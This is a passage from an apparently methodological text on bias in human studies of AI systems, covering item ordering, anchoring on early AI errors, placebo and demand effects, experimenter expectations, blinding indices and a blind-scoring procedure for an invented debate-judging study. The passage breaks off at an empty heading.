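Question order within a condition also affects labels. In a 2022 study by Beck and colleagues, annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. When the questions were on separate screens, annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 39.3% if it came second. The share they marked as offensive hardly depended on the order (35.4% and 33.8%), but it was 40.0% when both questions shared a screen. Perhaps annotators who object to a tweet register their objection on whichever question comes first. A hate speech filter trained on these labels would be stricter or laxer depending on the form's layout.

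The order of items within a task can also bias judgments. An annotator who expects half of a set of claims to be true may start looking for a false one after four true ones in a row. If everyone sees the items in the same order, this bias affects the same items for everyone, and averaging over more annotators doesn't remove it. Shuffling the items separately for each person turns the bias into noise.

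### Meeting an AI system's errors early

The order in which people see an AI system's outputs determines when they first notice it making a mistake. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a name supposedly given by an AI system. About half of the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year. The name was right for 19 pictures and wrong for 21. Some participants saw all the correctly named pictures first, and the rest saw all the incorrectly named ones first.

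Participants rated their trust after every five pictures, and the entomologists who saw the errors first gave significantly lower ratings on average. This isn't good evidence of anchoring, because participants were told to rate the system on everything they had seen so far. Across the eight ratings, the system's running accuracy averaged about 80% for those who saw the right names first and 17% for those who saw the wrong ones first. A person with a perfect memory and no bias would have produced the same kind of difference.

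The accuracy estimates people gave at the end are more convincing, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Entomologists who had seen the errors first still gave lower estimates. However, the effect of order on the final trust questionnaire fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders, presumably because they couldn't recognise many of its errors.

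In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) measured what people did as well as what they thought. They gave 110 students a tool that searched cooking videos and asked them to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well and four involved things it tended to get wrong. Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how well the tool did on the things it was good at. Order accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in error rates. Showing half the students explanations of the tool's answers didn't remove the effect of order. Researchers running oversight studies may naturally start with easy examples as a warm-up. If the AI system does well on those, they may measure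 more over-reliance than they would have with a shuffled list.

Other experiments found much weaker sequence effects. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around faces. Everyone saw 18 errors, but over three rounds the system's accuracy either rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 80% to 70%. People noticed these changes, but the order had no significant effect on their trust at the end. Having to correct the boxes did lower trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable.

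*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, a pair of experiments with 713 people. The researchers blurred photographs of faces to make the task harder, and gave people six seconds to accept the AI system's box or drag it to the right place. They then measured how much each person's final box overlapped with the system's.

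In the first experiment, 359 people saw 40 images in a single session. Between the first and second halves, the system's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group, stayed at 60% for another, and fell from 80% to 40% for the third. Order made a difference only for wrong boxes on difficult images, where the overlap was 19% for people who saw most of the errors early and 24% for the other two groups. The early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to follow the system. Their ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were nearly identical to the other groups', so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect. The effect is small, and each group saw its images in one fixed order, so chance features of that order could also have contributed.

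In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions, with a fake update of the AI system in between. The system's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, and the second session was the same for everyone. First-session accuracy had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the system in the second session or how they rated it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

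Several differences could explain why the results disagree. The insect study used the most extreme sequence possible, from every name wrong to every name right, while Honeycutt and colleagues moved accuracy by only 20 points. Task difficulty probably matters too. People can form a bad first impression only if they recognise the errors, which the novices in the insect study mostly couldn't do. They then need that impression only when they can't easily check an answer, and an unblurred face is easier to check than a blurred one or 30 cooking videos. The pretended updates are a weaker explanation for the 2020 result on faces, because Honeycutt and colleagues told only half their participants about updates and found no sign that order mattered more to the rest. No experiment has varied all these factors together, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits five results.

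People's impressions of an AI system can drift even when its performance doesn't change. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept the system's accuracy at 80% in all three rounds. Participants' estimates of that accuracy fell from the first round to the third when they checked faces, and rose when they checked the topics of textbook passages. If a team tested two identical tools, one in the first round and the other in the third, it would find a difference between them, and it couldn't safely predict the direction of that difference from a study of another task.

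### One condition each, or all of them?

In a between-subjects design, each person works under only one condition, so nothing can carry over from another. Honeycutt and colleagues chose this design in 2020 so that experience with one version of the system wouldn't affect how people judged the next. The design doesn't control for the order of items within a condition, which still needs shuffling.

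A within-subjects design, such as AB/BA, removes a different problem, the differences between people. Some judges are simply better than others, and some give everything a 6 out of 7. Comparing each person with themselves takes this out of the result. Without that comparison, a study needs more participants to reach the same precision. If *ρ* is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions, and the scores vary equally in both, then

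participants needed between subjects / participants needed within subjects = 2/(1 − *ρ*)

If people's scores in the two conditions are uncorrelated, the between-subjects study needs twice as many people, because each gives one score instead of two. With a correlation of 0.5 it needs four times as many, and with 0.8 ten times. In the invented debate study, 40 judges each answered ten questions in each format. If ability and chance contributed about equally to the variation in their scores, the correlation would be 0.5, and a between-subjects version would need 160 judges answering ten questions each. Giving every judge 20 questions in a single format would reduce this to about 120 judges.

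Recruiting the extra participants for a between-subjects study is affordable with an online panel but often impossible with doctors or security researchers. A crossover makes sense for experts if the conditions have little lasting effect, as when they rate finished outputs from two methods. Debate, critiques and explanations are more likely to teach people something they can use in the next condition, so the extra participants are worth paying for. A team that can't find them can still run an AB/BA crossover and analyze the first period as a small between-subjects study. If the first period and the full data give very different results, carry-over is one likely reason.

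## What participants are told and what they guess

Counterbalancing controls for the order in which participants see the conditions, but not for their beliefs about them. In the invented debate study, the headings, the advertisement and the researcher on the video call all gave judges reasons to expect more from debate, regardless of which condition they saw first. How much such beliefs change the results depends on where they come from and on whether the study measures opinions or performance.

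### The same text under a different label

The simplest way to measure a label effect is to show everyone the same text and vary only what they are told about its author. Jakesch and colleagues did this with Airbnb profiles that people had written. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), calling a profile AI-written lowered readers' trust only if they believed the set mixed AI and human profiles. The same paper reports that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unmarked ones more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. So labelling only the AI-written critiques in a study could also shift the ratings of the unlabelled human ones.

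Every profile in the Airbnb experiment had a human author, so the experiment couldn't compare the effect of the label with the effect of real authorship. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied both. Its 500 participants rated advice written by a language model or by people. The researchers told 255 participants that the advice came from an AI and the other 245 that it came from a human. Participants rated the model's texts higher for quality on average (4.05 against 3.46), whichever label they saw. But the AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 (0.21 standard deviations). Perhaps people can see that a machine's advice is well written and still doubt that it shares their feelings.

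Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment with short stories, average ratings were 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant. With roughly 85 readers per group, the 95% interval for the gap between the human and AI labels runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, so the experiment does not rule out an effect twice the size of the one on emotional empathy.

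Removing the labels may not be neutral either. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how source labels affect people's judgments of fallacies, asked participants which kinds of source they preferred. "No disclosure" came last, below "AI". Some participants also suspected that an AI had written comments labelled human because they were too polished, and others decided from the typos that comments labelled AI were written by humans. People who get no label will presumably make the same guesses, so it seems safer to give every condition the same bland description than to give none.

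### AI systems that do nothing

A label can also change what people expect of themselves. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* by telling people that an AI system would help them when there was none.

In the second of two experiments, people rearranged jumbled letters into words. They did 40 puzzles with no help and 40 with a sham AI that supposedly read their stress from a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. Half started with the sham AI. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Afterwards they still believed they had done better with the AI, so questionnaire results alone would have favoured the sham AI.

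The first experiment gave each person only one description, and its results were less consistent. People who heard that the puzzles would adapt to their mistakes expected to do better than the control group and later rated their performance higher. The webcam story produced neither effect reliably. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) did find a tiny change in performance. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to say which of two letters it was. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace to their stress. With the sham AI "active", the 58 people in the performance analysis took 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.1% right. With it "inactive", they took 611 milliseconds and got 89.4% right. Practice sped them up by 23 milliseconds from the first half of the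 session to the second, about three times as much as the sham did.

Kloft and colleagues told about half of their participants that the system was unreliable, had worsened other people's performance and raised their stress. These participants still tended to expect an improvement. In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and some had to pass a quiz on it before continuing. Even those who passed gave an average rating of 4.6, where 4 was neutral, when asked whether they would do better with the AI. Researchers therefore can't count on a modest description of a tool to remove people's expectations of it.

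In a third test, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with the same ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions: a plain mouse, one with "predictive AI", and one guided by a biosensor under the student's other hand. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the AI more believable. Students expected to do better with both AI versions, but their speed, accuracy, perceived workload and usability ratings didn't differ significantly across the three descriptions. A study of 28 people could easily miss an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues measured.

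In Aalto University's announcement of the letter experiment, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, co-author Robin Welsch concluded that many earlier studies may have been skewed in favour of AI. That is plausible for studies that asked people how well a system had worked, but less so for studies that measured performance, because an expectation effect of 0.7 percentage points can't account for much of a 10-point gain. But these tasks all leave little room for extra effort. Someone who expects a critique tool to find errors might search a document for longer, which could affect the results more than a few milliseconds' difference in a keypress.

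### Placebo controls

Medical researchers separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of believing in it by giving some patients a placebo. Procedures can be tested this way too. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) cites several trials that compared a procedure for treating irregular heartbeat with a sham version of it. A placebo critique tool would look the same as the real one and come with the same description, but lack the part that is supposed to help.

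Suppose reviewers find 60% of planted errors with no help, 64% with a sham tool and 70% with the real one. The usual comparison, real tool against no help, gives a benefit of 10 points:

70 − 60 = (70 − 64) + (64 − 60)

Six of those points come from the critiques' content, and four come from reviewers' belief that they have help. Without the sham, researchers would credit all ten to the critiques. Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library for user studies that dealt with placebo effects and found 27 relevant publications, only four of which used a placebo control.

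A sham critique is harder to make than a sugar pill, because it has to be believable without affecting how well reviewers do. If it points them to harmless passages, it wastes their time, and they may find only 55% of the errors. The real tool would then beat the sham by 15 points, which is more than its benefit over no help. Researchers can detect this problem by including a group that gets no help. Some interpretability researchers use real explanations taken from the wrong case as shams, as in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026).

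*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving the control group a "place-holder" interface that has the same layout with the AI features switched off. This keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of a better-designed screen for an effect of the AI. It doesn't equalise expectations, since people in the control group can see that they have no AI. When blinding is impossible, the guidelines advise researchers to say so explicitly.

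### Pleasing the interviewer

People may also favour a technique because they think the researcher wants them to. *Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known measurement of this effect in technology research. The study interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, some of them students at an elite scientific institute and the rest auto rickshaw drivers. An interviewer introduced one of two phones with the words "this phone uses my new player", played a short music video on each, and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same.

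In the first experiment, the phones and videos were identical. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 among those with a preference. The ratio was 5 to 1 (35 to 7) when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, and 2.1 to 1 (19 to 9) with a local interviewer.

In the second experiment, one video was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. The interviewer either said nothing about whose players they were or said that the one showing the worse video was hers. Each row below covers 50 men.

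| Participants | Who claimed the bad video | Preferred bad video | Preferred good video | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

There is strong evidence that interviewers can sway people's answers, but weaker evidence that a foreign interviewer sways them more. The difference between interviewers was not significant in the first experiment (p = 0.13) and barely significant in the second (p = 0.049). The foreign interviewer also brought a second person, so the drivers may have been responding to the translator or to being outnumbered. The script called the player both "new" and "my", so some men may have assumed that newer meant better, which would be an effect of the label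 rather than a wish to please the interviewer.

The men's explanations did not help detect the bias. One student who had watched the same video twice praised the interviewer's version for its better frame rate. Dell and colleagues concluded that participants genuinely seemed to believe the interviewer's phone was better. If they are right, asking judges to explain their preferences won't fix the problem, and neither will asking them to be honest, which the script had already done.

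### What the experimenter expects

Dell's interviewer told people which phone was hers. Experimenters can also influence people without telling them anything, and one famous finding may have depended on such influence. In 1996, the psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported that people walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words related to old age. This is an example of priming, in which exposure to an idea affects later behaviour.

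In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat the result. They used hidden infrared sensors to time 120 students walking down a corridor, and sealed the word puzzles in envelopes so that the experimenters wouldn't know who had received the words about old age. The students took about the same time whether they had seen those words (6.27 seconds) or not (6.39 seconds).

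Doyen and colleagues then recruited ten new experimenters to test five people each. They told half of the experimenters that primed people would walk slowly and the other half that primed people would walk fast, and this time made it obvious who had been primed. To make the prediction convincing, they secretly had an actor play each experimenter's first participant and behave as predicted. They also said that the sensors were unreliable, and asked the experimenters to time people with a stopwatch as well. These are the average times in seconds:

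| Experimenters expected primed people to be | Timed by | Primed | Not primed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | Sensors | 6.95 | 6.52 |
| Slower | Stopwatch | 7.25 | 6.73 |
| Faster | Sensors | 6.07 | 6.01 |
| Faster | Stopwatch | 5.80 | 6.43 |

The sensors show that primed people walked more slowly, but only when their experimenter expected them to. Experimenters who expected fast walkers recorded a difference of 0.63 seconds on their stopwatches that the sensors didn't detect, so their expectations had affected the measurement and not the walking. Automatic scoring would remove the stopwatch error, but not the effect of experimenters' expectations on how people walked.

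The experimenters had followed a strict script, so a script alone is not enough protection. But the study compared only five experimenters with five others, because Doyen and colleagues assigned expectations to experimenters, not to participants. They found no sign that participants with the same experimenter resembled one another, though with five participants per experimenter they could easily have missed it.

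### Online surveys

If demand effects were always as large as those in Bangalore, few human studies would be believable. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people and told a random portion of them what the researchers hoped to find. In one experiment, people said whether they would support an attack on a country that was developing nuclear weapons, which was described as a democracy to some of them and as a non-democracy to others.

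Telling people the hypothesis made them more likely to identify it later, typically by 5 to 22 percentage points, but no more likely to give answers that supported it. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people an extra 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect in the nuclear weapons experiment by 14 points. It made no detectable difference among people from a commercial survey panel.

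This may be because people who answer surveys alone at a computer don't much care what the researchers want. Or they may not notice, an objection that the blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) takes up. Mummolo and Peterson's data partly support the objection, since many people couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. If inattention is the explanation, the result gives little reassurance about debate studies, whose judges have to read long transcripts closely.

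Later studies make it less likely that inattention explains everything. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) applied strong pressure to participants in a university laboratory and on two online platforms. They pushed the two sides of each comparison in opposite directions, as a dishonest researcher might, and could not eliminate or reverse any of four classic effects. However, the abstract of their paper, *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, also reports false positives in the larger online samples when the true effect was zero. Strong pressure could therefore make a safety technique that does nothing appear to work.

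*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, with 2,254 participants, also fits the pattern of small effects online. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects, and that researchers can measure their possible influence where doubts remain.

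### Pushing participants both ways

*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, describes a way to bound the effect of participants' wish to please researchers. Researchers can't observe how participants would behave without that wish, so they tell one random group that they expect people to do more of something than usual, tell another that they expect less, and compare how the groups behave. If the wish to please was already affecting behaviour no more strongly than these statements do, behaviour without it lies somewhere between that of the two groups.

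For a comparison between two conditions, the method needs four groups. Write *T* for the average result with the technique and *C* for the comparison condition, with + for an upward push and − for a downward one. Then

lowest plausible effect = *T*₋ − *C*₊

highest plausible effect = *T*₊ − *C*₋

Suppose judges are right 76% of the time in debates when the instructions say "We expect judges who see these instructions to be more accurate than usual", and 74% when they say "less accurate". In consultancies, the figures are 66% and 64%. The true benefit of debate then lies between 74 − 66 = 8 and 76 − 64 = 12 points, before allowing for chance. Even 8 points is well above zero, so demand is unlikely to have produced the whole result. With only 40 judges, though, each group would have ten people, and chance variation would be much larger than differences this small.

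De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tried the method on about 19,000 people in 11 standard economics tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or working for pay. The mild wording, which began "We expect that participants...", produced an average gap of 0.13 standard deviations between people pushed toward higher responses and people pushed toward lower ones. A blunter version, which began "You will do us a favor if...", produced a gap of 0.6 standard deviations. In the task that tested whether pay makes people work harder, even the blunt wording did not eliminate the effect of pay.

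The method assumes that people move in the direction of the push rather than defy it, which they did on average. It also assumes that the push is stronger than any demand already in the study. A sentence on a screen is probably stronger than the hints in an ordinary online survey, but it may not be stronger than the influence of working for months alongside the people who invented the technique.

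### Which safety studies are most exposed

None of these experiments tested debate or critiques, so applying them to safety research takes some judgement. Anonymous votes on a public website most resemble the online surveys, because voters never meet a researcher. On Chatbot Arena, they also don't know which models they are comparing. A study that recruits strangers from an online panel and runs entirely in a browser is similar, provided its instructions don't reveal which option the researchers favour.

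Studies with a few carefully trained judges are closer to the interviews in Bangalore. The judges may talk to the researchers every week, know which technique the team has been developing, and hope for more work. Employees who test their own company's tool have a further reason to want it to succeed. Researchers choose these participants because they are often the most skilled and attentive available, but they are also the most able to work out the hypothesis and act on it.

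What the study measures matters as much as who takes part. Accuracy scored against an answer key is harder to inflate than a rating, because participants can give a tool 9 out of 10 to be kind but can't answer a hard question correctly just by wanting to. Accuracy can still be biased, since judges who hope debate will win can lower their accuracy on the consultancies by taking less care.

### What a debate judge need not know

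A judge can't be blinded to the format of a debate, because the technique being tested is two advisers answering each other's points, and the judge has to read those arguments. A drug trial can give both groups identical-looking pills because a drug can work without patients knowing they've taken it.

The researchers' hypothesis is easier to hide. Besides automating the sessions and giving each judge only one format, the team in the invented study could make two cheap changes:

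- **Names.** "Format K" and "Format R" can replace "Verified debate" and "Single adviser (unreliable)". Letters from the middle of the alphabet don't suggest a ranking, as "A" and "B" might.
- **Recruitment.** The advertisement can say "Judge arguments about short stories". This is true, and the team can explain the rest at the end.

None of this requires lying to participants. A false cover story might hide the hypothesis better, but Mummolo and Peterson argue that it may be unnecessary in many online surveys.

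Even with these changes, a judge who sees both formats may reasonably suspect that the more elaborate one is the researchers' own. At the end of the session, the team can ask judges to pick the hypothesis from a list that includes its opposite and several decoys. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, 33% of people given no hint chose correctly from six or seven options, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The team can then check whether debate has a larger advantage among judges who guessed correctly. A larger advantage wouldn't prove a demand effect, since careful readers may be better at both guessing hypotheses and judging debates.

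### Testing whether blinding worked

Where researchers do try to hide the condition, as with a sham critique tool, they can test whether they succeeded. The standard measure is an index that the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues published in 2004. Participants say which condition they think they were in or answer "don't know", and the researchers calculate for each group

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group

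If 60 of 100 people with the real tool guess correctly, 20 guess wrongly and 20 don't know, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. An index of 1 means everyone guessed correctly, 0 means right and wrong guesses were equally common, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly. We would expect 0.40 if 40 people knew their condition, 40 tossed a coin and 20 declined to guess. With 100 people, the standard error is 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.56 and excludes zero.

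That doesn't show that the blinding failed, because people may just like to think they have the real tool. If the sham group's index is also 0.40, people in both groups can tell which tool they have. If it is −0.40, then 60 of the 100 people with the sham also believe they have the real one. Expectations are then the same in both groups, so the placebo control has worked even though neither index is zero.

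The timing of the question affects the answer. People who have just found a dozen errors with the tool's help may conclude that they have the real tool. A high blinding index would then reflect the tool's effectiveness rather than a flaw in the blinding. Asking after the first few tasks reduces this problem, though it may also start people wondering which tool they have. Kloft and colleagues asked participants whether they had believed in the AI only after revealing the deception. Only 27 of 64 said they had fully believed in it, but some of the others may have doubted it only in hindsight.

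## Blind scoring and blind analysis

Scorers and analysts can bias a study's result after the participants have finished, even if they record nothing they believe to be false. In the invented debate study, the two people scoring the judges' written explanations could see which format each explanation came from, and the analyst could see which exclusions favoured debate.

### How borderline cases tip a result

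Suppose a rater marks 100 critiques from each of two methods as useful or not. For each method, 40 critiques are plainly useful, 40 are plainly useless and 20 could go either way. If the rater doesn't know which method produced each critique and accepts half of the borderline ones from each, both methods score 50%. If the rater does know and favours the new method, they might accept 14 of its borderline critiques and only 8 of the old method's. Those 6 changed verdicts out of 200 give the new method a lead of 54% to 48%.

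Each of those verdicts is defensible, so the rater is unlikely to notice anything wrong. A second rater with the same sympathies would agree closely with the first.

Observers' expectations can bias even simple recording. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper about research on animal behaviour, cites evidence that two-thirds of the recording errors in several psychology studies favoured the observer's hypothesis. If the observers had been careless but neutral, about half would have.

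### The same patients, assessed twice

The best measurements of this bias come from medicine, because in some trials one assessor knows which treatment a patient had and another assesses the same patient without knowing. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were mostly matters of judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. For each type of assessor in each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96).

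That is a large bias. If half the comparison group fails to recover and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.8, the treatment cuts the failure rate from 50% to 44%. Multiplying that odds ratio by 0.64 makes the failure rate appear to fall to 34%.

The blinded and unblinded assessors in a typical trial still agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients who had the new treatment, and 18% fewer in the comparison group.

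A companion review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), covered outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors reported a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did. The blinded assessors reported an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, so the exaggeration was about 68%, though the interval was very wide (14% to 230%).

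The biggest gap came from a trial of a facial wrinkle filler. The doctors who had treated the patients examined them in person and found a benefit of 1.57 standard deviations, while three investigators working from photographs found 0.47. Raters using this wrinkle scale normally agree closely, but that agreement evidently didn't prevent the bias.

Some of that gap may be unrelated to blinding, because a photograph can miss things that a doctor sees in person. In the six trials where both assessors used the same procedure, the exaggeration was only 0.09 standard deviations, and the interval included zero. In the other ten it was 0.30. The two intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the overall estimate of 0.23 is too high.

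The bias also doesn't always favour the new treatment. One trial in the 2012 review compared a pill with an intravenous form of the same drug, and the unblinded assessors seem to have favoured the intravenous form. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also suggest that conscientious assessors may overcompensate for the bias they expect in themselves. A team therefore can't score its outputs unblinded and then subtract a standard correction.

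*Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compares 83 matched pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The unblinded experiment had the larger effect in 63% of pairs, and unblinded effects were about 27% larger on average. But the experiments in each pair were done by different people, and the unblinded ones tended to be smaller. Small studies often need a large effect to get published. Holman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show that the lack of blinding caused the difference.

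### Why MetaBLIND found no difference

The strongest evidence on the other side is the MetaBLIND study. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) compared blinded and unblinded trials within each of 142 meta-analyses, which each pool trials on the same medical question and together covered 1,153 trials. For subjective outcomes, the average odds ratio in trials with unblinded assessors was 1.01 times that in trials with blinded assessors (0.86 to 1.18), so there was no sign of exaggeration. Blinding patients or healthcare providers made no clear difference either. Hróbjartsson was also an author, and he and his colleagues wrote that the result surprised them.

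The most likely explanation is that MetaBLIND compared different trials, whereas the earlier reviews compared two assessments of the same patients. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials without blinding may also admit a wider range of patients and control the treatment less closely, both of which could make the treatment look less effective. If these differences multiplied the odds ratio by 1.15 and biased assessors multiplied it by 0.87, the two effects would cancel almost exactly.

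A more common explanation is that bias affects only subjective outcomes, so studies that include objective ones dilute it. This may account for some earlier results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled four comparisons between trials that mixed both types of outcome, and also got a ratio of 1.01. Dilution can't fully account for the MetaBLIND result, because its main analysis of assessors left out objective outcomes. However, that analysis defined "subjective" broadly enough to include heart rate, and only 8 of its 46 meta-analyses had highly subjective outcomes, such as depression scores. The ratio for those 8 was 1.10, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.63, which is too wide to rule out a substantial bias. By contrast, about four-fifths of the trials in the 2012 review had clearly subjective outcomes.

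The assessors may also have differed. Most trials in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure, and an unblinded assessor who has performed the procedure has a personal interest in its success. Only one of MetaBLIND's 46 meta-analyses was about surgery, and more than half were about drugs. This explanation is a guess, because the 2012 review found no significant link between an assessor's involvement in a trial and the size of the bias.

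The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The 2012 review's interval extends up to 0.96 and MetaBLIND's extends down to 0.86, so both are consistent with an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% in the odds ratio.

Comparisons within trials deserve more weight than comparisons between trials on whether knowing the treatment can change a score. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates the within-trial evidence as moderately certain and the between-trial evidence as less certain, though it finds signs of exaggeration in both. MetaBLIND is still a good reason to doubt that the average bias across medicine is as large as 36%. A researcher scoring the output of a technique they spent a year building is probably more like the doctor who injected the filler than a nurse recording a heart rate.

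### Which AI outcomes need blind scoring

According to the paper on nestmate recognition, observations are most prone to bias when the thing measured is poorly defined, hard to perceive or a matter of judgement, and when the observer has an interest in the answer. In studies of AI, the need for blind scoring depends mainly on how much judgement the scoring requires.

| Outcome | What the scorer decides | Need for blind scoring |
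|---|---|---|
| Rating a description of a feature (a pattern of activity inside a neural network) | Whether a loose match counts | High |
| Critique quality | Whether a flaw is real and worth raising | High |
| Error tagging | Whether an oddity is an error, and how serious | High, but lower with strict definitions |
| Written answers checked against a key | Whether a near miss is correct | Moderate |
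| Multiple-choice accuracy against a fixed key | Nothing | Very low |

Even with blind scoring, researchers can bias multiple-choice accuracy by discarding questions as "ambiguous" after seeing in which format participants answered them correctly. Blind analysis can prevent this.

### A blind scoring procedure

In the invented study, 40 judges each gave 20 explanations, for a total of 800. The team could score them blind as follows, with help from a colleague who does no scoring.

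1. *Strip the identifiers.* The colleague gives each explanation a random code and keeps the list that links codes to formats. File names, dates and the format column all go. "The second debater convinced me" becomes "an adviser convinced me".
2. *Mix the formats.* All the explanations go into one list, which the colleague shuffles separately for each rater. If the raters scored the debates on Monday and the consultancies on Tuesday, a stricter mood on Tuesday would look like a difference between formats.
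3. *Add repeats and decoys.* Forty explanations appear twice, far apart, to show how consistent each rater is. Twenty more are decoys that the colleague has written. Some are obviously good or bad, to check that raters are paying attention. Others come in pairs that differ only in a phrase hinting at debate or consultancy, so a consistent gap between their scores measures the raters' bias directly.
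4. *Rate.* The raters work separately, using a written scale with examples. They then guess the format of a sample of explanations.
5. *Lock the ratings.* The raters settle any disagreements, and the colleague saves a dated copy that nobody can edit.
6. *Unblind.* Only now does the colleague match the codes to the formats and remove the decoys and repeats.

The 60 extra items add 7.5% to each rater's work. If the raters settled their disagreements after unblinding, the bias could return in the borderline cases.

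### When style gives the source away

Removing names doesn't help much if a rater can recognise a method by its style. One model may write long critiques with headings while another writes two plain sentences. After a few dozen examples, a rater could correctly match most critiques to their model without labels.

In medical trials, too, the material being assessed can reveal which treatment a patient received. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials whose assessors had clearly become unblinded, for example because an X-ray showed ceramic material from the experimental treatment. They also cite a hip-fracture study in which researchers digitally altered X-rays to hide the type of implant, and the alteration did not make surgeons' ratings less reliable.

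The equivalent for text is to put every output into the same template, with the same headings and a similar length. This is riskier than editing an X-ray, because a text's style may be part of its quality. Shortening a critique can remove the detail that made it useful, and tidying a rambling one can improve it. The team can have separate raters score the original and edited versions of a small sample. If the editing changes one method's scores more than the other's, the template has introduced a bias.

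Before rating starts, the team can also test whether a simple program can identify the source. If the program is right 80% of the time using word count alone, the raters can probably do as well.

Raters' guesses, like participants', are another check on blinding, but the team needs to look at each rater separately. In a massage trial, *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, the assessors' overall scores on Bang's blinding index were close to zero, at 0.09 for treated patients and −0.10 for the control group. But one assessor answered "I do not know" every time, and another scored 0.27 and −0.23. The second assessor tended to guess "treated" for everyone, so these scores are not evidence that the assessor recognised the treatment.

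Recognising a style matters less if the raters don't know which style belongs to the team's own method. Outside raters who have never heard the hypothesis are therefore useful even when the outputs can't be disguised, though they may favour particular AI systems.

### What an analyst can change

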